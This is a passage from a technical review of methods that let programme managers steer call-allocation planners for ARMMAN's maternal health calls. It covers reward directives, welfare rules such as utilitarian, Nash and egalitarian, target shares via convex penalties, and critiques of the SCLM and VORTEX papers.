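A manager may still want to spread calls evenly. Herlihy and colleagues point out that health workers can find it unacceptable to shut a patient out, and may abandon a planner that does so. But an even spread does less good when calls go to mothers who respond less, and the manager should be able to decide whether to accept that. A separate instruction such as "call each high-risk mother at most once" would make that decision explicit.

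### Eight states instead of two

The two-state model limits which directives a reward can express. As long as engagement has a positive worth, changing that worth multiplies a mother's index by the same factor in both states. The mother in the first worked example has a one-week default index of 0.27 when she is not listening and 0.09 when she is. This three-to-one ratio never changes, so no such reward can make the planner prefer to call her while she is listening.

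Jain and colleagues also tested a version with eight states, each labelled with three binary digits. This gives each mother seven reward differences instead of one, and the learner has more freedom to follow a directive about states. But the new policy also made more calls to mothers in state 110, which nobody had requested.

The way rewards act on calls offers a likely explanation. A directive concerns the state in which a mother gets a call, whereas a reward influences the planner through the states she may reach afterwards. Looking one week ahead,

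index of state s = γ × Σ [P(s′ | s, call) − P(s′ | s, no call)] × R(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states s′ she could be in next week. The reward for her present state appears in the sum only as one of next week's possibilities, because she collects this week's reward whether or not anyone phones her.

Suppose the manager wants more calls to mothers in some state A, and a call to a mother in A raises her probability of moving to a good state G by 0.3. The learner can raise the index of A by increasing the reward for G. An increase of 1 adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the index. If a call to a mother in state 110 also raises her probability of moving to G, by 0.2, the same increase adds 0.18 to the index of 110, although the manager never mentioned that state.

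The learner could correct this if the record contained enough counter-evidence, but having eight states makes that harder. Learning separate rewards for 2,127 mothers means fitting 17,016 numbers to only 21,270 yes-or-no decisions in a ten-week record. Each mother has at most ten weeks of data, so many of her eight states will appear once or never. Her rewards in those states depend on how the model fits her decisions in other states. Sharing rewards among similar mothers would ease the shortage, but it would treat those mothers as alike.

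An unrequested change isn't necessarily bad, and mothers in state 110 may be good people to call. But the manager would have to notice the change in the what-if charts, and a chart divided only into the directive's two groups wouldn't show it.

### Many moved calls, few extra listeners

Jain and colleagues also tested other directives. These increased calls to the favoured groups by 9% to 260%, but listening often changed by 1% or less. The exception was a directive that moved calls towards mothers for whom a call makes a larger difference. It increased calls to these mothers by 260%, and listening rose by 11%.

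Only small changes in listening should be expected, because the programme calls few mothers. It makes 71 calls a week for 2,127 mothers, so about 3% of them get a call in any week. Wang and colleagues estimated what a similar share of calls achieved in another ARMMAN dataset, with 18 calls a week for 639 mothers over seven weeks. Compared with making no calls, 126 randomly assigned calls added about 15 instances of listening, or one for every eight calls. Their best method added about 50, which means it raised listening in only about 1% of the 4,473 mother-weeks in the data. If the whole effect of calling is this small, moving some calls from one group to another can hardly change total listening.

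A percentage increase in calls can also make the effect look larger than it is. An increase of 260% might mean 36 calls a week instead of 10. If each of the 26 extra calls raised the chance of listening by 0.3, about eight more mothers would listen the following week. That is a visible change in a group of 100 mothers but less than 0.4% of all 2,127, before subtracting the listeners lost among the mothers who would otherwise have received those calls.

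That subtraction matters because the planner is already set to maximise total listening under the default reward. If it does this well, a directive that changes its plan cannot raise the total, so any gain in the favoured group comes with at least as large a loss elsewhere. A lower total need not count against the directive, since a manager who values high-risk mothers' listening twice as much as other mothers' should accept a small fall. If the aim was to change who gets help, the directive should be judged by whether it moved calls to those mothers, not by total listening.

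More worryingly, the manager may wrongly expect high-risk mothers to benefit more from calls. Sharma and Wilder (2024) examined this assumption in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using five randomised trials of grants to poor families in India, job training, two medical treatments and smaller school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk of a bad outcome benefited somewhat more on average, but the benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Where the researchers could estimate individual benefits accurately, choosing people by estimated benefit worked much better than choosing them by risk. This was usually true even when they gave extra weight to people who were worse off.

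ARMMAN's risk score is likely to be an even weaker guide to the effect of a call. Sharma and Wilder measured risk by predicting the outcome that the help was meant to improve. ARMMAN's score reflects a mother's education, income and phone ownership, and does not directly measure whether a phone call would make her listen. This may be why the directive based on the effect of a call stands out from the others.

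The method's true gain could be much smaller than 11%, because the simulation uses the same transition probabilities as the planner. A mother whom the model wrongly rates as responsive will still respond in the simulation. Sharma and Wilder found that the data in most of their trials were not good enough to predict individual benefits accurately, and they got their favourable results by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance.

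Listening is only a means to better health, so Dasgupta and colleagues examined whether more listening led to better health in a randomised trial with 34,453 registered mothers. The trial used the ordinary goal of more listening, with no group directive. Listening rose by 3.6% among the mothers who received calls and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. In the first two of the three cohorts, 31% of the called mothers were still taking calcium pills after delivery, compared with 24% of the others, and 28% were still taking iron pills, compared with 23%. More of the called mothers also gave an adequate answer about their baby's birth weight. The researchers found no clear difference on nearly twenty other questions, and in the third cohort they found none on any question.

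With that many questions, chance alone would typically produce about one difference at the usual 5% level, and the result for iron did not reach that level. The survey also left out mothers in the called group who had not answered the health worker's call, but it could not leave out similar mothers in the comparison group, because nobody in that group was called. Women who answer calls may take better care of their health anyway. So a survey of this size probably could not link an increase in listening of 1% or less, as in most of WHIRL's directives, to any change in health.

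## What happens when the expert's priorities for different groups conflict?

A manager may have several priorities, such as "prioritize low-income mothers and older mothers". The number of calls is fixed, so doing more for one group usually means doing less for the other. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) propose a system called the Social Choice Language Model, which balances such priorities using an explicit rule that the user picks.

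### Two priorities and one budget

The wording of the request can be interpreted as very different rewards. One reading makes engagement worth 1 for mothers who are both older and on a low income, and 0 for everyone else. Another adds the two priorities, so that engagement is worth 2 for a mother in both groups, 1 for a mother in only one, and 0 for the rest. A low-income mother of 22 has an index of zero under the first reading. Under the second, she can be chosen for a call, but similar mothers who are also older rank ahead of her.

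Giving older and low-income mothers equal worth doesn't mean they get equal numbers of calls, because the planner still gives more calls to the mothers who respond most to them. If those are mostly older mothers, low-income mothers may get few calls.

Verma and colleagues plotted many candidate rewards for the same request by how much each helped the two groups. A candidate is on the Pareto front if no other candidate does better for one group without doing worse for the other. In an earlier method, the Decision-Language Model, a language model both writes the candidate rewards and chooses one. It sometimes chose a candidate on the front that strongly favoured one group, which might be what a manager wants. In other cases it mistakenly chose a candidate that harmed one of the groups, although another candidate was better for both.

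### Shifts that nobody requested

A request about one feature also changes the outcome for others, because features go together. When the researchers asked for priority for low-income mothers, the benefit to highly educated mothers fell. (Benefit here means the number of weeks in which a group's members listen, with later weeks discounted.)

Giving more calls to low-income mothers can leave highly educated mothers with fewer, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of low-income mothers and 40% of the other mothers are highly educated, and each income group gets 100 calls, spread evenly within it. Highly educated mothers then receive 10 + 40 = 50 calls. If 60 calls move to the low-income group and are still spread evenly, highly educated mothers receive 16 + 16 = 32. The planner could have kept them at 50 by giving them 34 of the 40 calls left for the higher-income group, but a reward based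 only on income doesn't favor that split over any other.

### Generating and scoring candidates

The Social Choice Language Model separates writing rewards from choosing one. In each round, a language model writes four candidate rewards as short pieces of code, reviews how each would divide the benefit among groups, and picks one to build on in the next round. After five rounds, a separate component called the adjudicator chooses the final reward from all 20 candidates, not just the ones the language model picked.

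The adjudicator first scores every candidate against every clause of the request. In the more expensive version, the language model writes a separate reward for each clause alone, such as "prioritize older mothers". The program simulates the policy that a candidate produces and adds up how much of the clause's reward it collects. The score is the change from the default policy:

score = (total under the candidate − total under the default) / total under the default

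If the reward for older mothers totals 100 under the default and 110 under the candidate, the score is 0.10, or 10%.

Every score is measured against the clause's reward, so an error in that reward affects them all. In one of the paper's examples, the request was to focus on young mothers, but the language model's code rewarded mothers who had completed between six and nine years of school. That may be a mistake made in preparing the example. If the same error happened in use, the adjudicator would rank all 20 candidates by the wrong goal, and the scores would look normal.

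The version that needs less computation shows a language model each candidate's code and distribution of group outcomes, then asks it to rate the candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause. This avoids the extra rewards and simulations, but a five-point scale can't distinguish finely between 20 candidates.

### Three ways to combine the scores

A welfare function then turns each candidate's scores into one number. The user chooses among three:

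- The utilitarian rule picks the candidate with the highest sum of scores.
- The Nash rule picks the one with the highest product.
- The egalitarian rule picks the one whose lowest score is highest.

With these three invented candidates, each rule picks a different one:

| Candidate | Gain for low-income mothers | Gain for older mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | **11** | 10 | 1 |
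| B | 7% | 3% | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| C | 4% | 4% | 8 | 16 | **4** |

All three candidates are on the Pareto front, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which is best. The user can also give the clauses different weights. If the gain for older mothers counts three times as much, the weighted sums are 13, 16 and 16, and A no longer has the highest.

The rules belong to one family, the generalised p-mean. For ℓ clauses with scores s₁ to s_ℓ, it is

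f_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_ℓ^p) / ℓ)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p = 1 is the average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p give more weight to the lowest-scoring clause.

The definition requires positive scores, but a percentage change can be negative. Changes of −5% and −4% for the two groups have a product of 20, which is higher than the product of 18 for gains of 3% and 6%. A program that multiplied the raw changes could therefore select a reward that harms both groups. Multiplying ratios to the default would prevent this, since 0.95 × 0.96 is less than 1.03 × 1.06. But it would also change the trade-off between the groups, because for small changes a product of ratios ranks candidates almost exactly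 as the sum of the changes does. In the table above, the ratios for A multiply to 1.111 and those for B to 1.102, so the Nash rule would select A.

### A clause against side effects

The user can add a clause such as "do not change how the benefit is divided by education". The program scores this clause by the earth mover's distance between the group outcome distributions under the candidate and the default. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving shares of benefit between education brackets, where work is the size of the share moved times the number of brackets it travels.

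Suppose the low, middle and high brackets receive 30%, 40% and 30% of the benefit under the default, and 40%, 40% and 20% under a candidate. The smallest change that turns the first split into the second moves 0.1 of the total down two brackets, from high to low, so the distance is 0.2. If the same 0.1 had moved only from the high bracket to the middle one, the distance would be 0.1. Measuring only the share that moved would give 0.1 in both cases.

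The program rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 within the pool, presumably with 1 for the smallest shift. As a result, the added clause can dominate a utilitarian choice even when all the shifts in the pool are small, unless the user lowers its weight. For example, a candidate that gains 20% for the requested group and scores 0.5 on the shift has a sum of 0.70. It loses to a candidate that gains only 5% but scores 0.9 on the shift, for a sum of 0.95.

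A further optional clause asks for the highest total benefit across all mothers, because the requested group may respond little to calls.

### How much can noisy scores cost?

Simulated scores and language-model ratings are both estimates. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the damage when every reported score lies between α times and 1/α times the true score, for some α between 0 and 1. The p-mean rises when scores rise, and doubling all the scores doubles it, so each candidate's reported welfare lies within the same factors of its true welfare. Hence

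true welfare of the selected candidate

≥ α × its reported welfare

≥ α × the reported welfare of the truly best candidate

≥ α² × the true welfare of the truly best candidate

The middle step holds because the adjudicator selected the candidate with the highest reported welfare. The loss, or regret, is therefore at most 1 − α² of the best candidate's welfare, which is 19% when α = 0.9. The worst case occurs when the best candidate is worth 10 and another is worth 8.1, but both are reported as 9 and the adjudicator picks the worse one.

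The guarantee is weaker than it looks when scores are percentage changes. If even one candidate's true gain of 1% appears as 3%, α can be no higher than 1/3, and the bound allows a loss of 89%. If a gain appears as a loss, no positive α is possible. "Best" also means the best of the 20 candidates, so the bound does not cover better rewards that the language model never wrote.

### Results on two-part requests

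The main test used 2,100 simulated mothers based on ARMMAN records, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Each of 12 two-part requests paired a high or low value of one feature (age, income or education) with a high or low value of another. The researchers ran each request on 15 versions of the problem, for a total of 180 cases. They measured the change in benefit for the most extreme bracket of each requested feature, because a test based on their own method's scores would have favored that method.

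| How the reward was selected | Sum of the two gains | Smaller of the two gains |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores, utilitarian | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Simulated scores, Nash | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulated scores, egalitarian | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Language-model ratings, utilitarian | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Language-model ratings, egalitarian | 8.2% | −1.6% |
| Language-model ratings, Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |

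Simulated scores clearly helped, but the ratings did not reliably help. With the Nash rule, the ratings did worse than the Decision-Language Model on both measures. The Nash and utilitarian rules gave nearly the same results with simulated scores, as expected if the program multiplied ratios close to 1.

More surprisingly, the egalitarian rule protected the worse-served group no better than the utilitarian rule, though its total gain was ten points lower. It does better only when "low" and "high" cover more brackets. With three brackets, the worse-served group's change averages −2.0% under the egalitarian rule and −4.4% under the utilitarian one.

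With three brackets, however, the sum of the two changes is negative for every method, partly because broad groups have little room to gain. In one distribution in the paper, the three lowest income brackets account for about 85% of the benefit. The extreme brackets, by contrast, can be tiny. In the main measure, "older mothers" are those recorded as aged 51 to 60, who account for about 1% of the benefit in the same distribution, so a large percentage gain for them may take very few calls. A manager who asks for priority for older mothers probably means women in their late thirties.

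### Results with the added clauses

A second comparison added six requests with a single priority to the 12 above, for a total of 18. The Social Choice Language Model used simulated scores and the utilitarian rule, and the Decision-Language Model was again the language-only baseline.

| Method | Gain for requested groups | Unrequested shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language-only baseline, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.30 |
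| Language-only baseline, also asked to limit shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with added clauses | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Asking the language model in words to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the gain. The explicit clause cut the shift by about two thirds. Some of that advantage comes from the test's design, because the adjudicator selects on the same distance that the test measures, while the baseline had to estimate the shift from lists of numbers. A fairer test would give the language model the computed distances.

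The rise from 13.1% to 15.4% is odd, since an extra goal should not improve the result on the original one. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.9 points, so chance may explain the rise. The clause scores may also be a poor guide to the gains that the test measures, and a candidate with fewer side effects may have happened to produce larger gains.

Favouring particular groups also lowered total benefit, by 5.4% compared with the default when the system used priorities alone. The clause for total benefit reduced this loss to 3.9%, but the gain for the requested groups fell from 13.1% to 8.9%.

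### Who decided how mothers respond?

ARMMAN has made too few calls to estimate their effects well, so the researchers used real records only for the probabilities without a call. They generated the effect of a call from a weighted sum of the mother's features plus random noise. In one dataset, the weights for age, income and education were 0.8, −1.5 and 1. In the others, age or education had a weight of 10, which makes the effects far too large for probabilities unless the program rescales or clips them.

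These weights largely determine how severe the conflicts are. If age has a weight of 10, calls to older mothers have a much larger effect than calls to younger ones, so the test's design ensures that favouring young mothers greatly reduces the overall benefit. The comparison between methods is still reasonable, because all of them were tested on the same invented effects. But the percentages don't predict the results ARMMAN would get, especially as the planner could call 10% of the mothers each week in the test, compared with about 3% in the Mumbai programme.

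### What is left to the expert

According to *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a welfare function is appealing because it separates the statistical task of learning preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them. The Social Choice Language Model makes this separation for clauses, and a manager can see the scores and ask why B beat A. However, the manager has to choose a rule, and the rules' names don't reliably indicate what they do here.

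"Egalitarian" here means equal gains over the default rather than equal outcomes. If listening rises from 20% to 22% in one group and from 60% to 66% in another, the rule treats them equally because both have gained a tenth, even though the gap has widened from 40 points to 44. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, apply the same rules to the outcomes themselves. In their example, two units of help can produce outcomes of 1 and 12 for two groups (the utilitarian choice), 3 and 8 (Nash) or 5 and 4 (egalitarian). They also point out that when the egalitarian rule is applied to outcomes, a group that is badly off and hardly responds to help can absorb the whole budget.

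Adding scores has a hidden assumption too. According to a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), a sum requires a unit of gain to mean the same for everyone, while a minimum requires comparable levels. With percentage gains, the unit depends on the size of the group. If low-income mothers listen for 1,000 weeks in total under the default and older mothers for 100, one extra week adds 0.1% to the first group's score and 1% to the second's. The utilitarian rule therefore gives ten times as much weight to an extra week of listening by an older mother, which few managers would expect from the name "utilitarian". Killian and colleagues found a similar bias towards small groups when they applied the Nash rule to group totals, and had to correct for it.

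The manager can avoid this choice by letting a language model balance the priorities. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the default reward and has a language model add small bonuses, which it adjusts after seeing the results. In a simulation of 800 mothers, the default reward gave low-income mothers 22% of the help and high-income mothers the rest. Adding a preference for low-income mothers raised their share to 75%. Every preference tested lowered the total benefit. The manager never sets a weight, but the paper's proof assumes that the language model's bonuses correspond to an implicit one, so the trade-off remains and is harder to inspect.

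It may be better to show the manager a few finished policies. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every p-mean with p up to 1. On ARMMAN data, a single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best available welfare under every rule, and a set of two raised this to 98.2%. So the exact rule may matter less than the debate about it suggests, although policies with similar welfare can still treat age and education groups quite differently.

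The program could also infer the rule from the manager's decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) give the example of two people who would receive benefits of 3 and 0 under one option and 1 and 1 under another. A utilitarian prefers the first option and an egalitarian the second, so each choice narrows down p. They prove that a learner can recover a good approximation of the rule from a moderate number of such choices, even when some are mistaken. The result assumes that a single rule from this family produced all the choices, and their experiments used simulated choices from a known rule, so it remains open whether a real manager is that consistent.

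## Can a reward make the planner hit a target share for a group?

A manager may ask for a specific split, such as "half the calls should go to low-income mothers". An ordinary reward can't express this, because it scores each mother's situation separately and the planner adds up the scores. Under the manager's request, the value of one more call to a low-income mother depends on how many calls her group has already had, and a score based only on her own situation can't reflect that total.

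*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference in general terms. Every policy produces a distribution, which is how often each action happens in each situation. Ordinary planning multiplies these frequencies by their rewards and maximises the sum, so doubling a frequency doubles its contribution. A target share is a condition on the distribution. Missing the target by twenty points may be four times as bad as missing it by ten, and a sum of fixed rewards cannot reproduce that penalty. The paper studies convex goals, whose penalties curve upwards like a bowl.

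### All of the calls or none of them

Suppose a planner has 100 calls to make. A call does 1 unit of good in group A and 0.8 in group B. Each group has at least 100 members, and everyone within a group is identical. The manager wants more calls for B and adds a bonus b for each one. If B's share of the calls is x, the average payoff per call is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × (0.8 + b) = 1 + x × (b − 0.2)

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end. The planner sends every call to A if the bonus is below 0.2 and to B if it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, all splits are equally good, so a 50:50 split is no better than 90:10.

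A bonus of b for each call adds exactly b to a mother's Whittle index in every state, whereas a higher reward for engagement multiplies the index. Adding b for each call is the same as adding b every week and subtracting it in the weeks without a call. The weekly reward doesn't affect the plan, so the break-even reward for not calling rises by b. The group's members therefore stay in the same order, with those who respond most to a call first, but WHIRL's random editing does not preserve this order.

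Rewards attached to individuals could produce a 50:50 split by raising 50 particular members of B above everyone in A. But this would single out 50 people who are no different from the rest of their group.

### Differences between people

When people in the same group benefit by different amounts, B's share rises gradually with the bonus instead of jumping. Suppose each group has 100 members, and the benefit of a call is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 in A and from 0.3 to 1.3 in B. With no bonus, B gets 40 of the 100 calls. Each extra 0.02 of bonus moves one more call to B, so a bonus of 0.2 gives B exactly half. If the benefits range only from 0.95 to 1.05 in A and from 0.75 to 0.85 in B, B gets no calls at a bonus of 0.1 and all of them at 0.3, with each extra 0.02 in between moving ten calls.

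Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove a version of this for decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. If the law required equal detention rates across races, the best rule would set a separate risk cut-off for each race. Their proof assumes that no sizeable group of people has exactly the same risk score. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the result to partial fairness, where the decision maker gives up some benefit to narrow a gap without closing it. Both results concern one-off decisions, so they don't cover the effect of this week's calls on next week's states.

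That assumption fails at ARMMAN, where all the mothers in a cluster, about 53 on average, have the same transition probabilities. A small bonus that lifts one cluster past the cut-off could therefore redirect a large part of the week's 71 calls.

If the target is a share of calls, the planner can avoid the problem by reserving calls for each group and ranking people within it. In the example with widely spread benefits, calling the top 50 in each group gives a cut-off of 1.0 in A and 0.8 in B. The 0.2 gap between the cut-offs is the bonus that would have produced the same split.

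A quota, however, uses up B's calls even in a week when they would do little good. In *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, Çelebi and Flynn show that a fixed group bonus is the best rule only for an authority that is risk-neutral over diversity, and a quota only for one that is extremely risk-averse. They propose adjusting each person's priority according to how many people from the same group have already been chosen. A manager who says "about half" probably wants a rule like this.

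### A penalty for missing the target

In the first example, with identical people in each group, the manager could subtract a penalty for missing the target. If the penalty is the squared distance of B's share from 0.5, and it counts as much as the average benefit per call, the planner maximises

1 − 0.2x − (x − 0.5)²

The best share is 0.4, where the total is 0.91, compared with 0.90 at the target of 0.5 and 0.75 when every call goes to A. The planner stops short of the target because moving the last few calls to B would lose more benefit than it would save in penalty. At 0.4, the penalty falls at a rate of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 as B's share rises. That rate is the implied bonus, and it exactly offsets the 0.2 of benefit lost on each call that moves from A to B.

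If the penalty counts ten times as much, the best share rises from 40% to 49%, but the implied bonus is still 0.2. So a planner given only the bonus can't determine which of the two shares the manager wants.

The same reasoning applies to any smooth convex penalty. The right reward is the original reward minus the penalty's gradient at the best distribution. But finding the best distribution requires solving the problem first, so the planner has to find the reward by iteration.

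Even the right reward may not make the planner hit a target share. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as the goal. This is because every ordinary reward has at least one best policy that makes no random choices, while some convex goals can only be met by mixing actions. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) applies this point to inferring goals from behaviour. If an expert's decisions come from a target share, there may be no fixed reward for a learner to find.

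A penalty with a sharp corner at the target can make the planner hit it exactly. *Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) includes a goal that adds a fixed bonus for each unit up to a target and nothing after that. In the example, any bonus above 0.2 for each call to B, up to half of all calls, makes 0.5 the best share. Because the bonus depends on a running total, it is no longer an ordinary reward.

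### Finding the bonus step by step

In the example, repeatedly computing the bonus from the current split and planning again never settles on a split. If every call goes to A, the slope of the penalty gives a bonus of 1, which sends every call to B. The bonus is then −1, and every call goes back to A.

Zahavy and colleagues solve this by computing the bonus from the average of all the splits so far:

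| Round | B's average share before the round | Bonus for B | Calls go to | B's average share after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | A | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | B | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | A | 0.40 |

After five rounds the average has reached the best share, though no single round came close to it. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average converges in general, and that its error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Their method can use any ordinary planner in each round, so a programme could keep its existing software.

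The solution is the average of the policies, so the programme has to carry out a mixture of them. It could call only members of B in two weeks out of five, which few managers would accept, or split each week's calls by lottery. Herlihy and colleagues use a lottery that guarantees everyone a minimum chance of help. They make people's chances add up to the budget and never draw more names than it allows.

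Other methods change the policy gradually instead of replanning from scratch. The gradient then acts as a reward that depends on the current policy, so the learner must estimate it again at each update (*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, 2026). For restless bandits, *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies planning with rewards that cannot be split into a separate reward for each person.

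A programme can also adjust the bonus while it runs. Balseiro and colleagues treat it as a price on each resource. After every decision, the price rises if the decision used more than the current target and falls if it used less. The price can fall below zero and become a subsidy for use. They prove that the total loss, compared with perfect foresight, grows only with the square root of the number of requests, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero. In their advertising experiment, fairness improved a lot for a small loss of clicks. But the proof assumes that requests are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, whereas in the calling programme this week's calls affect who needs one next week.

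Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, apply the idea to a restless bandit. Their example is a charging station for electric cars, where each car has to finish charging before it leaves. They add a group bonus λ to the Whittle index of every car that can still finish in time, and update it at each step:

new λ = old λ + α × (target rate × arrivals − completed jobs)

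where the counts are for that group, α is a small step size, and λ cannot fall below zero. A group that falls behind its target gains priority until it catches up. The evidence comes only from simulations, but the rule is simple enough for ARMMAN to try in its own simulator.

### A share of what, and over what period?

"Half for low-income mothers" could mean half the calls or half the results. Suppose a call raises the chance of listening by 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B. An equal split of calls then gives B 40% of the extra listeners. The planner would have to make 60% of its calls to B to give each group half of them.

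Sharma and Meshram compared a target for a group's share of resources with a target for its results. In one simulation, cars in group B made up 30% of arrivals, needed more charging and had less time to spare before they left. Reserving 30% of the chargers for group B led to fewer completed jobs in the group than a bonus aimed at completing half of them. This is not surprising, since the two policies had different aims and the comparison did not hold their cost equal. The bonus also reduced profit, though by less as the number of chargers grew. Targets for results can have odd side effects too. Wilms and Heitz show that for some measures of fairness, the best rule picks the people in a group who are least likely to succeed.

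The period matters because a policy can meet a target on average and miss it every time. If a coin toss decides each week whether all the calls go to A or to B, B's expected share is 0.5 and the penalty on that expected share is zero. But B's actual share is always 0 or 1, so the penalty each week is 0.25. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that most work on convex goals optimises for the expected outcome, although users experience the actual outcomes. It also proves that the loss from this mismatch shrinks as the number of trials grows.

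Assigning each call by lottery would largely remove the problem at ARMMAN's scale. If each of 71 weekly calls has an even chance of going to B, B's weekly share typically differs from half by about six percentage points, and its ten-week share by about two. The variation would be larger for small groups, so a quota would be safer.

### Keeping the original reward

VORTEX, the system by Xiong and Tambe that adds bonuses to the default reward, aims to reach a preferred distribution without giving up the programme's original goal. Each round has four steps:

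1. A language model reads the request and proposes a bonus or penalty for each level of income, education and age.
2. The existing planner adds these to the original reward and makes a new plan.
3. The program compares the total benefit and the requested group's share with those of the previous round.
4. It puts the comparison into words, with advice on which bonuses to change, and adds this to the language model's next prompt.

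The Decision-Language Model, by contrast, writes a whole new reward and may drop the original goal. VORTEX always keeps the original reward, but a large enough bonus can outweigh it, so the protection depends on keeping the bonus small. If the planner solves its problem exactly, a new plan cannot lose more of the original reward than it gains in bonuses, so the loss is at most the difference in bonus between the groups times the number of calls that move. The suggested values in the prompt range from −0.02 to 0.02, so for a request about one feature, the loss is at most 0.04 per moved call. By comparison, a week of engagement in the simulation is worth 0.6 more than a week without it. Xiong and Tambe don't state this limit, but it supports their approach better than their theorems do.

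### Problems in the theorems

A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of benefit and closeness to the preferred distribution, according to the paper's first theorem. The "only if" part needs convexity. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on the two goals. None is worse than another on both goals, so all three are Pareto optimal, but the third doesn't maximise any weighted sum. With weights that add up to 1, it always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. If the planner can use each of the first two policies half the time, it averages 5 on both goals, so the third policy is no longer Pareto optimal and the theorem holds. A strict index ranking doesn't mix policies in this way.

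The second theorem turns the preferred distribution into a bonus, but the formula in the main text lacks a minus sign that the appendix includes. In the example with groups A and B, the slope of the penalty at a share of 0.4 is −0.2, so the main text's formula would penalise calls to B when B has too few. The main text also adds the bonus whether or not the planner calls the mother, so the bonus is a constant and doesn't affect the plan. The appendix and the prompt both restrict it to mothers who get a call.

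Even with these slips corrected, the two problems aren't equivalent, contrary to the theorem. The proof replaces the curved penalty with its tangent line at the current split, which is accurate only for small changes. If every call goes to A, moving them all to B would leave the real penalty at 0.25, but the line gives −0.75. A bonus computed at the best split does make that split optimal, though it may make others optimal too.

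According to the third theorem, the loop converges to a Pareto-optimal policy. The proof assumes that the total score changes smoothly with the bonus, and it shows convergence only to a point where the slope is zero. When the people in each group are identical, the slope is zero almost everywhere. For example, bonuses of 0.05 and 0.06 both leave every call with A, so the procedure could stop there and count as having converged. The proof also contains a formula in which a larger bonus always increases the original benefit. That can't be right, because the planner already maximises the original benefit without a bonus.

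Finally, the proof assumes that the verbal advice approximates the gradient, with errors that average out or stay small. Xiong and Tambe call this their most critical assumption and defend it by pointing to the structured comparison of runs. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested methods that revise prompts through such "gradients". The methods often improved results, but the gradient analogy did not accurately explain their behavior.

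### What happened in the simulation

Xiong and Tambe simulate 800 mothers, 100 of each of eight types, and the planner can make 400 calls a week. Low-income mothers' share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%, or from 88 calls a week to 300, although the request was only to "slightly prefer" them. The printed prompt, a template for all the features, sets a target of 50%. If the low-income test used that target, the share went from 28 points below it to 25 points above it, which is only a small improvement by squared distance.

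Mothers of the same type are identical, so a bonus that lifts one type above another can move up to 100 calls at once, a quarter of the weekly total. The types also rank closer together than the original split of calls suggests. For mothers who aren't listening, a call has the same immediate effect on low-income and high-income mothers of the same age and education. High-income mothers rank higher only because they are more likely to keep listening afterwards, so a moderate bonus can reverse the order for many mothers at once.

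In a printed run for another request, to favour older mothers, the program gave the wrong advice. Older mothers began with 47.6% of the calls. The language model set a bonus of 0.02 for older mothers and a penalty of 0.01 for younger ones, and the older mothers' share rose to 53.3%. The program reported that it had met the 50% target, but still recommended a larger bonus for older mothers to reach it. A true gradient would have pointed towards a smaller bonus. In the second round, the language model returned the same values, the share was 54.0%, and the program repeated its advice.

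The second round also shows how noisy the comparisons are. The bonuses had not changed, so the rise of 0.7 points and the fall of 14.2 in total benefit must both be due to chance. In the first round, total benefit fell by 63. An exact planner could have lost at most 34, even if the run lasted the full 50 weeks (5.7% of 20,000 calls, at 0.03 each). Much of the loss must therefore come from chance or an inexact planner, but the program would still present the whole loss to the language model as an effect of the new bonuses.

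Xiong and Tambe found that VORTEX gave steadier results over five rounds than the Decision-Language Model, whose total benefit dropped sharply in one test. They did not compare VORTEX with a simple numerical rule like Sharma and Meshram's, which raises the bonus when the group is below its target share and lowers it when the group is above. With such a rule, the language model would only have to turn "slightly prefer" into a target share, and the manager could check that number before the system reassigned any calls.

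## Could the expert compare whole outcomes instead of giving instructions?

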